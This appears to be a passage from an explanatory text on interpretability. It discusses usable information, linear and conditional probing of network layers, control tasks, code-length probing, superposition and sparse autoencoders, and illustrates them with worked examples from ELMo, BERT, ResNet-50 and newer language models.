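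A year before Kirsh's paper, Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, asked for whom information is explicit, a question that both views tend to overlook. Chater began from a flaw in Dretske's distinction between digital and analog form. If we describe a retina as being in one of two states, with or without the image of a ferret on it, then the retina already carries "ferret" in digital form, and a ferret detector further along would be redundant. Chater replies that nothing in the brain responds to the retina under that description. The cells that receive its signals respond to local chemical states, which do not divide into ferret and non-ferret.

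Chater defines explicitness relative to a process. A state carries information explicitly for a process if it carries the information in digital form and the process is causally sensitive to it. In one example, a heap contains small green blocks and large red ones. Someone who wants only the red blocks and has a shovel must first sort the heap into two piles, because a shovel picks things up by where they are. Someone with a loose net does not need to sort, because the small blocks fall through the mesh. Similarly, a cash register makes the total of a column of figures explicit for most shoppers, but someone who can add the column at a glance does not need it.

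### Information that never appears in a layer

A system can also depend on information that it does not represent at all. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from a remark that Daniel Dennett reported. The designer of a chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival's play, although nothing in the rival's memory had that content. Cummins describes several ways this can happen.

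Information may lie in the order of operations. Suppose a program that looks for faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be working, even if the program has kept no record of this. Similarly, the tenth stage of the face-detection cascade runs only on windows that have passed the first nine.

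Information may also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" can lead a driver to Cummins's house without mentioning its location. The driver could not work out the location from the directions alone, because the same directions would lead somewhere else if the streets were different. Likewise, Unit B's firing indicated a dog only because of the other items on the list.

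Finally, a system can follow a rule without representing it. A novice who knows that an unplugged appliance won't start has to infer that the plug needs checking, while an expert may just follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins argues that the expert's rule is different knowledge from the novice's belief, and that it isn't knowledge at all if it is only an instruction the system carries out. A rubber band, for example, stretches when pulled without having any belief about stretching. A unit's weights are like such an instruction, because they determine how the unit responds but don't appear in its activity.

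A probe relies on differences in activity between inputs, but the weights and the order of the stages are the same for every input, and by Shannon's measure a constant carries no information. If a probe does not find a rule in a layer's activity, that is therefore no reason to think that the system does not follow the rule.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea of information for a particular reader into a quantity. We first choose a class V of readouts. Each readout f looks at an input x and assigns a probability to every possible value of the property Y, and the class must also include readouts that ignore the input. The uncertainty that remains for the best readout in the class is

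H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log2 f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gave to the correct value. Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the readouts may only approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readouts that ignore the input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that with a smaller class, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the usable information X gives about Y may also differ from what Y gives about X.

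The smallest useful example is XOR, or "exactly one". Let x1 and x2 be independent random bits, and let y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Together the two bits determine y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. Let V be the set of linear readouts. Each computes a score s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and applies the same S-shaped curve as in the small network to get the probability that y is 1.

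For the four possible inputs the scores are

s00 = b, s01 = w2 + b, s10 = w1 + b, s11 = w1 + w2 + b

so s00 + s11 = s01 + s10 whatever the weights are. When the correct answer is 0 the penalty is L(s), and when it is 1 the penalty is L(−s), where L(t) = log2(1 + e^t). The four penalties are therefore L(s00), L(s11), L(−s01) and L(−s10), and the four numbers in brackets add up to zero. Because L curves upwards, the average of four of its values is at least its value at the average, which is L(0) = 1. No linear readout can get below 1 bit of uncertainty. Guessing "50 per cent" every time also gives 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

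Now add a layer with two units:

d1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

d2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The sum d1 + d2 is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A linear readout with the score 20·(d1 + d2) − 10 gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99995, leaving less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty. Larger weights bring this uncertainty as close to zero as we like, so the usable information about y has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

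| Information about | Measure | From x1 and x2 | From d1 and d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bits differ | Shannon | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the bits differ | Usable by a linear readout | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The value of x1 | Shannon | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| The value of x1 | Usable by a linear readout | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The layer has made one property usable but lost information about another. Its output is the same for "both 0" and "both 1", so half of the time x1 can't be recovered from it. The total information about the two bits falls from 2 bits to 1.5, as the inequality allows. Neither x1 nor x2 alone carries any information about whether the bits differ, but d1 alone carries about 0.31 bits. The inequality allows this too, because it limits a unit to the information carried by all of its inputs together, not by any one of them.

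XOR can also decrypt messages. In the one-time pad cipher, the sender XORs each bit of a message with a random key bit, and the receiver XORs the result with the same key bit to recover the message. If x1 is the encrypted bit and x2 is the key bit, the layer above decrypts the message bit by computing y. Without the key, x1 carries no information about the message, even in Shannon's sense. But most ciphers use a short key for a long document. The encrypted text then usually determines the contents in principle, although recovering them may take an infeasible amount of computation.

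Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with the plain version. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information sets no limit on the computation used to extract it. Decryption increases only the usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point, and measures usable information for single examples, where the value can be negative if a readout would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

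Usable information is defined by the best readout in the class V, however hard that readout would be to find. If V contains every short program, it contains one with the right key written into it, so the topic counts as usable from the encrypted document even if nobody knows the key. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation when they say that usable information does not measure how many examples are needed to learn a readout. They contrast it with a method by Voita and Titov, which also counts the bits needed to describe the readout.

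### Untangling in vision

Vision neuroscientists reached a similar idea through geometry. DiCarlo and Cox describe crumpled surfaces that successive visual areas untangle. As the surfaces are untangled, the Shannon information about object identity stays the same or falls, while the information a linear readout can use rises.

This can happen in a ring of eight light sensors. Object P lights two neighbouring sensors, and object Q lights two sensors with a dark one between them. Each object appears equally often at each of the eight positions, so there are 16 possible patterns, all different, and the sensors carry a full bit about which object is present. But each sensor is on for two of P's positions and two of Q's, so any weighted sum of the sensors has the same average for P as for Q. By the argument used for XOR, the usable information about the object is therefore 0 bits.

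We can now add a layer of 16 units, each of which computes "both on" for one pair of sensors. Eight units take neighbouring pairs, and eight take pairs with one sensor in between. P at any position activates exactly one unit in the group for neighbouring pairs, and Q activates exactly one in the other group. A readout that adds up the activity in each group can then identify the object with negligible uncertainty. The layer loses no information, since each of the 16 patterns still produces its own response, and a weighted sum can also recover the position. The layer rearranges the patterns in a space of 16 dimensions instead of eight, where a flat cut can separate the two objects.

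The example also suggests why the brain does not untangle everything in one step. The new layer has one unit for every possible pattern, which is feasible for 16 patterns but not for photographs. V1 has far more neurons than the retina has ganglion cells, but not nearly enough to have one for every possible image. The visual areas must share units between patterns and make partial progress at each stage. This fits the earlier finding that linear classifiers succeed on IT but not on the simulated V1.

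A code that involves many neurons can be explicit or implicit in this sense, but an implicit code must involve many. *Neural Representations Observed* points out that everyone in the debate about the motor cortex accepts a distributed code. To learn how fast an animal's arm is moving, one has to read many neurons, even if a simple sum is enough.

Artificial networks show a similar change. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probe trained on the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers misclassified 94 per cent of test images, and the probe trained on the last misclassified 31 per cent. Part of that improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of a block over the whole image, which gave the first probe 256 inputs and the last one 2,048.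 But from the eighth block to the thirteenth the number of inputs stays at 1,024, and the error still falls from 77 to 51 per cent, so that improvement must come from the way the network has rearranged its activity.

### Whether a weighted sum is the right reader

The argument for linear readouts is that one downstream unit can compute little more than a weighted sum with a threshold in one step. The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear classifier, as Alain and Bengio note, so a linear probe at that point has the same form as the network's own readout. Success with a weak readout is also easier to interpret. If V included networks with a hidden layer, a readout could get the full bit about XOR directly from x1 and x2, and the layer with d1 and d2 would seem to have contributed nothing.

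However, later stages can perform more than one step. A linear readout recovers nothing about the object from the ring of sensors, but the two-layer system recovers everything from the same sensors. Similarly, the brain can recover information from the retina that a linear readout would miss. The next step also isn't always a weighted sum. Attention layers in language models multiply activities together, and the branches of a real neuron can combine signals before they reach the cell body. Hewitt and colleagues mention proposals that a network stores the structure of a sentence as squared distances between words, or in a curved geometry. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately don't say which class is correct.

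A linear readout can also be too powerful. It can read a whole layer at once and give each unit any weight, however large, while a neuron connects to only part of the layer before it and receives noisy inputs. A difference that the readout recovers with huge weights might be too small for any neuron to detect.

Linear readability can also rise without any learning. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent after the random layers. Those layers made the digits more explicit for a linear reader only because a random nonlinear mixture of the pixels happens to spread the images apart. High linear readability therefore doesn't show that a layer has learned to represent a property.

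These objections show that V should match the stage that does the reading, not that we should go back to Shannon information. Chater's example of measuring a curved line illustrates this. To use a ruler, one first has to lay a string along the curve and pull it straight, while a measuring wheel can follow the curve directly. Whether the curve's length is explicit therefore depends on which instrument will measure it. For a unit whose output goes to ordinary threshold units, a good choice of V is a linear readout restricted to the connections that exist. If we want to know what the rest of the system could still extract, V has to include everything the remaining layers could compute, and by that standard the early layers will often do as well as the late ones.

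## Probing a layer for more than its input already gave

Researchers estimate the usable information a layer holds about a property by training a probe on that layer. The probe's score depends on the layer, on how much the probe can learn by itself, and on how easily one could read the property from the network's input.

### The procedure

Suppose we want to know at which layers of a language model a linear readout can recover each word's part of speech.

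1. Choose the property and collect labelled inputs, in this case sentences in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Freeze the network so that its weights can't change, run the sentences through it, and record the activity h_k of every layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate linear probe to predict the labels from the activity.
4. Test each probe on sentences that it did not see in training.

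The probe has the form

p(label | h_k) = softmax(W·h_k + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only W and b. The average of −log2 p for the correct label, measured on the test sentences, estimates H_V(Y | h_k), the uncertainty that remains for the best linear readout. Many studies report the probe's accuracy instead.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers trained linear classifiers on brain scans. Alain and Bengio applied it to image classifiers in 2016, and likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The probes' error fell through ResNet-50 with only one rise, from 76 to 77 per cent, where the network shrinks its image and doubles its channels. This regularity surprised them, because training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes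 linearly separable. However, their probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output. If a network needs a property only as a step towards something else, we have no reason to expect that property to keep getting easier to read up to the last layer.

### What the probe learns by itself

A layer from which we can tell which word is present lets a large enough probe memorise a dictionary. The probe can then label "the" as a determiner even if nothing in the layer concerns parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 and applied it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. In this control task "cat" might always count as a preposition. To do well, a probe has to identify each word and memorise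 its tag. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has an embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, and two further layers that bring the context in. The first of those two gave these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
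| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The thousand hidden units improve accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the probe uses nearly all of this extra capacity to memorise. The larger probe also often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of a plural and a proper noun itself, rather than reading the combined label from the layer.

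Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. On ELMo's second contextual layer, the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower than on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity to guess the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly objects to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain the random labels. Each random label is a function of the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the labels easy to learn. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer rather than an overly powerful probe.

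High selectivity is also hard to interpret. A network with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's embeddings, still had a selectivity of 20.6. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That may be true of the embeddings, but the random layers above them had learned nothing.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the probe's complexity in its score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's activity for every word, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Once Bob has the probe, each label takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

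One way to pay for it is the online code. Alice sends a first block of t_1 labels at the full price of log2 K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t_1·log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels in block i+1 | activity)

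where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. When the relation between activity and labels is simple, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the message is short. The variational code instead sends the probe's weights directly, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The two codes gave similar results.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
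|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Code length corrects this, since the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight, while code length gave the right order for all ten. Changing only the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers, but it did not affect their ranking by code length.

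Code length is a clear improvement on accuracy, but it gives a different result from selectivity on ELMo. The first contextual layer is better for parts of speech when measured by code length, while the second is better when measured by selectivity. Neither measure separates what the layer adds from the information already in the word alone. Code length also still depends on which family of probes is used.

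### How powerful a probe should be

All these methods treat a probe's power as a danger. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a layer R and a property T, then every probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H_q(T | R) is the probe's average penalty. A better probe has a smaller penalty and so gives a tighter bound, while restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, finding a property in a layer is the same as learning the task.

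The argument is valid, but it has the same problem as mutual information. If every sentence produces different activity, the estimate describes the language and not the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and use their method to study the effect of context. For parts of speech, BERT, a language model that reads context on both sides of a word, gave a higher estimate than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, so a contextual layer can add little.

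A later paper with the same two lead authors offers a way to choose between simple and powerful probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the layer. For the last layer of a classifier this gives a linear probe. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, only the attention heads can combine the activity of several words. A head multiplies the words' activity by two matrices and compares the results to give each pair of words i and j a weight w_ij. The researchers trained new matrices so that these weights would give the probability of a sentence's syntax tree:

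q(tree) = (product of w_ij over the tree's links) / (the same product, summed over all possible trees)

They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT, at the seventh layer, and far fewer from an untrained network of the same design. When they made the two matrices identical, as earlier syntax probes in effect had, the best result was only about 23 bits, so the earlier probes had underestimated what a head could extract. Although one head could extract 28.0 bits, BERT's own heads did not compute weights that look much like syntax trees, and whether BERT uses this information remains open.

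This principle applies the earlier point that V should match the stage that does the reading. But a probe of the right form can still get its answer from information that was already easy to read in the layer's input.

### Conditional probing

The usual remedy is to probe a baseline as well, such as the embedding layer, and subtract its score from the layer's. This can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a language has four equally common words. "The" is always a determiner, "of" is always a preposition, and "run" and "walk" are each a noun half of the time and a verb the other half. The four tags are equally likely, so the uncertainty about a word's tag is 2 bits. The baseline is the word's identity, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for "run" and "walk" and none for the other two. The average is 0.5 bits, so the baseline provides 1.5 bits.

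Now take a layer with a single unit that fires when "run" or "walk" is a noun. When it fires, the tag is certain. When it is silent, three tags are equally likely. On average this leaves about 1.19 bits, so the unit provides 0.81. Subtracting the baseline gives

0.81 − 1.5 = −0.69 bits

The layer appears worse than useless, although it resolves every case that the baseline leaves open.

Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. In conditional probing, the researcher

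1. trains one probe on the baseline and the layer's activity together,
2. trains another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the layer's activity, and
3. subtracts the second probe's performance from the first's.

If we measure performance by the average of log2 p for the correct label, the result estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

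where B is the baseline, h the layer's activity and Y the property. In the four-word language the baseline leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the baseline with the unit leaves none, so the result is 0.5 bits. The layer gets full credit for what it adds and no penalty for what it omits.

This quantity also isn't zero for every unit. In the XOR example, d1 and d2 add 1 bit of usable information to x1 and x2, even though x1 and x2 completely determine them. Apart from estimation error, the quantity can't be negative, because a probe can always give the layer zero weight.

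Hewitt and colleagues returned to ELMo's two contextual layers, using linear probes for coarse parts of speech and the embedding layer as the baseline:

| Method | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline's score | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Conditioning on the baseline | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.02 bits |

The change from the first row to the second measures the information that the embeddings make usable and the layer does not, which is 0.02 bits for the first layer and 0.04 for the second. So about half of the first layer's apparent lead came from keeping more of what the embeddings already provided. Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this, but the first layer is still slightly ahead in the second row.

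The remaining lead is too small to be strong evidence. For sentiment, conditioning on the baseline gave the first layer 0.17 bits, while subtraction gave it 0.18. With exact values, conditioning never gives less than subtraction, so the estimates must contain some error.

In RoBERTa, a model like BERT with twelve contextual layers, subtraction suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditioning shows that only the part already in the embeddings fades, while the rest persists into much deeper layers. The apparent loss is therefore mostly a loss of information about the word itself. Conditioning also makes the layers look more alike for grammatical relations between words, but it makes no difference for names and sentiment.

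### Choosing the baseline

Conditional probing leaves the researcher to choose B, and the choice determines what the layer gets credit for.

| Baseline | What the layer gets credit for |
|---|---|
| The word's own embedding | Whatever the context has added, at this layer or an earlier one |
| The network's whole input | Whatever all the processing so far has made usable |
| The layer just below | Whatever this layer alone has made usable |

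Suppose the XOR network has another layer, which only copies d1 and d2. This layer gets 1 bit when the baseline is x1 and x2, but 0 bits when it is d1 and d2. Both results are correct, but only the second reflects the layer's local function. In a network like ResNet-50, whose blocks add their results to their inputs, conditioning on the layer below also removes the information a block merely passes on.

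With this baseline, if thirty layers each make a property slightly easier to read, each layer's share may be smaller than the error of the estimate. The shares also may not add up to the total, because one layer can make a property harder to read and the next can reverse that and be credited with a gain.

A baseline probe can do much better when it is given the whole input instead of one word. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probed the language model Llama-3-8B for whether a passage expressed ambition. A probe on the embedding of the passage's last token (a word or part of one) was close to chance, but a probe on the average of all the tokens' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was right 87 per cent of the time. A deeper probe can beat that average by at most 13 points, though nearly all of its success would seem to come from the network's processing if it were compared only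 with the last-token probe.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked four published claims against baselines of this kind. For each, Garg measured the floor, which is how well a classifier could predict the property from a crude description of the input. The ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the full input. For one of the claims, about the board game Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the others Garg could not estimate it and set it to 1, which can only lower the result. The probe's score then becomes

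share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The Othello claim was that Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves, tracks the board. Discs change colour during play, but a description that ignored these changes and recorded only who had placed each disc predicted the board with an accuracy of 0.80. A published linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 0.74. A probe for "mine, theirs or empty", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92 per cent of the gap. The claim therefore holds for the second way of describing the board, but the first probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks it.

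Another claim was that a chat model represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The published probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only short sequences from the text reached 0.92 to 0.98. The model may still have such a representation, but the conversations were written to reveal the attributes, so a probe of the model could add almost nothing. Claims about truth had stronger support. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers judged Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while a text classifier trained on the same statements was at chance.

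Subtracting Garg's floor from a layer's score, like subtracting any baseline, can hide information that the layer adds. A layer that scores below the floor, like the one that scored 0.74 for Othello, might omit who placed each disc but still contain the changes of colour, which conditional probing could detect. But Garg also identifies a limit of conditional probing. In a small transformer trained to combine the results of several studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed, but the most that any readout could have gained also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network was still recovering about 95 per cent of the possible gain. We therefore need to know the maximum possible gain on each dataset before we can compare conditional scores across them.

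### Inverting one layer at a time

Conditional probing measures what a layer makes usable. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its immediate input a layer keeps. They studied convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. They sampled patches from a layer's input, computed the layer's output for each, and trained a linear decoder to rebuild the patch from that output. Recoverability is the share of the variance in new patches that the decoder rebuilds. This method isolates the loss at one layer, whereas older methods reconstruct the whole image from a deep layer, which mixes the losses of all the layers in between.

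In seven of the nine image classifiers tested, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. The main reason was how much each layer had to compress its input. The measure of compression is the number of principal components (independent directions of variation) that account for 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the number of channels in its output. Four layers of ResNet-50 have identical dimensions, but their recoverability is 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, with compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 respectively. The layer with the highest recoverability is the one whose input varies in the fewest directions.

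They also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones. Of the 13 networks, which include four more trained on smaller images, 10 preserved less of the input with trained weights than with random ones, though the average difference was never more than about 0.1. Training evidently does not serve to keep the input intact.

Recoverability and conditional usable information can differ widely for the same layer. The best linear decoder rebuilds half of the variance in x1 and x2 from d1 and d2, so the XOR layer has a recoverability of 0.5, yet it makes a full bit newly usable. A layer that only copies its input has a recoverability of 1 and makes nothing newly usable. Recoverability also depends mostly on the features that vary most, so a detail that varies little hardly affects it, even if that detail determines the category. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders recovered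 more, so the published figures are lower bounds.

### Newer language models

ELMo and BERT date from 2018, and researchers have since repeated much of this work on larger models. Probing requires recording a model's activity, so the results come from models with published weights, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They confirmed that linear probes are more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Grammatical endings, such as plural or past tense, stayed readable at every layer, with accuracies of 0.9 to 1.0 in English. The base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", became harder to read with depth, and in Turkish the accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. This agrees with the RoBERTa result that later layers lose the word but keep its grammar. Selectivity for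 base forms was close to zero, which Li and Subramani attribute to surface correlations. But the low selectivity is weak evidence about the layers, because a base form is nearly a fixed function of the word, which makes the real task almost the same kind of look-up as the control task.

The steady improvement in probe performance with depth that Alain and Bengio found has not carried over to language models. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which used probes to guide systems that look up documents, the best layer was usually near the middle. *How Much is Left?* (2026) probed Qwen3-4B for the number of tokens it had still to write. The probe's error dropped mostly across the middle third of the network and then levelled off. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a linear probe that separated true from false statements well in the early to middle layers but less well in later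 ones. The final layer of a language model has to predict the next token, and these properties are at most steps towards that prediction.

The older view that early layers handle syntax and later layers handle meaning still broadly holds. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) found a similar order in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama by analysing the geometry of their activity without training a probe, although its evidence for meaning in the late layers is only suggestive. Claims about syntax trees need more qualification. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that syntax probes tend to link nearby words and do poorly on deeply nested structures, though the probes still identified syntactic links much more accurately than a linear baseline.

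Some newer studies also design their controls to test for the shortcut that seems most likely. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right 79 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for classifiers that saw only the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is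 chance and 1 is perfect.

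## Which unit to read: neurons, directions and learned features

A probe reads a whole layer at once, but many claims about content concern a single neuron. A neuron may be the wrong part of the layer to describe, because a network can spread a property over many neurons and can also use the same neuron for many properties.

### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, each item has its own unit, while in a distributed code, each item activates several units and each unit helps represent several items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart drew this distinction in *Distributed Representations* (1986) and defended distributed codes. Others concluded that a single unit in a distributed code has no meaning by itself. Thorpe wrote in 1995 that such units "cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units" (quoted in Roy, *A theory of the brain*, 2012).

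We can test this claim on the eight objects from the dog example. A local code for them needs eight units, but a distributed code needs only three:

| Object | A | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | on | on | on |
| Cat | on | on | off |
| Horse | on | off | on |
| Frog | on | off | off |
| Toy dog | off | on | on |
| Bell | off | on | off |
| Drum | off | off | on |
| Lamp | off | off | off |

A fires for the animals, which we can tell without looking at M or N. M fires for the dog, the cat, the toy dog and the bell, a set with no short name. If M fires, the object is the dog or the cat when A is on, and the toy dog or the bell when A is off. In this sense Thorpe is right that M's meaning depends on other units. But M's firing carries 1 bit by itself, because it always rules out the same four objects. M's content is a mixed set of objects. Hinton and colleagues describe distributed codes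 in much the same way. Each unit stands for a set, and the code represents an item implicitly, as the intersection of the sets whose units are active.

A code can become more precise when each unit responds to a broader set of points. Suppose that n units cover a k-dimensional space, and each unit fires when a point lies within a distance r of its centre. As the point moves along a line, the pattern changes whenever the point enters or leaves a unit's range, so the number of positions the code can distinguish along the line is proportional to n·r^(k−1). In a six-dimensional space, doubling r makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit alone locates the point less precisely. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. It works only if few points are present at once, because otherwise their patterns overlap and become hard to tell apart.

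Roy, by contrast, argues that the brain uses local codes widely. One of Roy's arguments draws on a model of reading with a unit for each letter. Each unit takes part in many words yet clearly stands for one letter, so a unit can have its own meaning even when it takes part in many patterns. This seems correct, and A in the table is another example.

Roy's evidence from the brain is weaker. In one experiment, researchers found four neurons in each of several epilepsy patients that responded selectively to four different pictures. The patients then saw two of the pictures superimposed and tried to bring out one by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the image according to the neurons' firing. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. The firing therefore distinguished these pictures, but the same neurons might respond to many things that the researchers never showed. Roy also mentions a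 neuron that responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) reports that Gabriel Kreiman, who coauthored the original work on such neurons, now doubts this line of research.

The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier with a unit for snow. Removing that unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. In language models, researchers have found single neurons in the middle layers that respond to Python code, and neurons in early layers that respond to many unrelated sequences of words. The latter are called polysemantic and, like M, have no short description.

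### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the superposition hypothesis, which explains why polysemantic neurons might be common. A layer of N neurons has room for only N directions at exact right angles, but when N is large it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to store more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then have to take part in several features, as *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out.

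The toy model behind the hypothesis squeezes M features into N neurons, with N smaller than M, and then tries to recover them. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), it computes

x = W·f

f′ = max(0, Wᵀ·x + b)

where f lists the strengths of the features, x is the activity of the neurons and f′ is the attempted recovery.

Two features can share one neuron if W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The neuron's activity is then f1 − f2, so positive activity represents f1 and negative activity represents f2. If only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly. If both are active with strength 1, they cancel out and the model recovers neither, which gives a squared error of 2. When each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average error is 2p². A neuron that stored only f1 would lose f2 every time it occurred, for an average error of p. Sharing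 therefore gives a lower error when p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found a sharp transition between storing features in superposition and not doing so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how the model stores more features as they become rarer. Coarse coding also requires features to be rare.

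If the hypothesis holds, a direction in the layer's joint activity is a better unit to read than a neuron. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* reported no unambiguous case of superposition in a real network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) still considers it unclear whether networks represent information this way.

### Sparse autoencoders

To read directions, we first have to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, builds on decades of research on sparse coding. A researcher records a layer's activity x on many inputs and trains a separate network to rebuild it:

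z = max(0, W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The entries of z, called latents, are the learned features. They usually far outnumber the neurons, but only a few should be active at a time. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. (A transcoder is a similar tool that predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.)

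Training minimises the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ z_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the total activity of the latents. Each decoder vector must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the activity arbitrarily small by lengthening the decoder vectors. Some versions drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of latents to be active.

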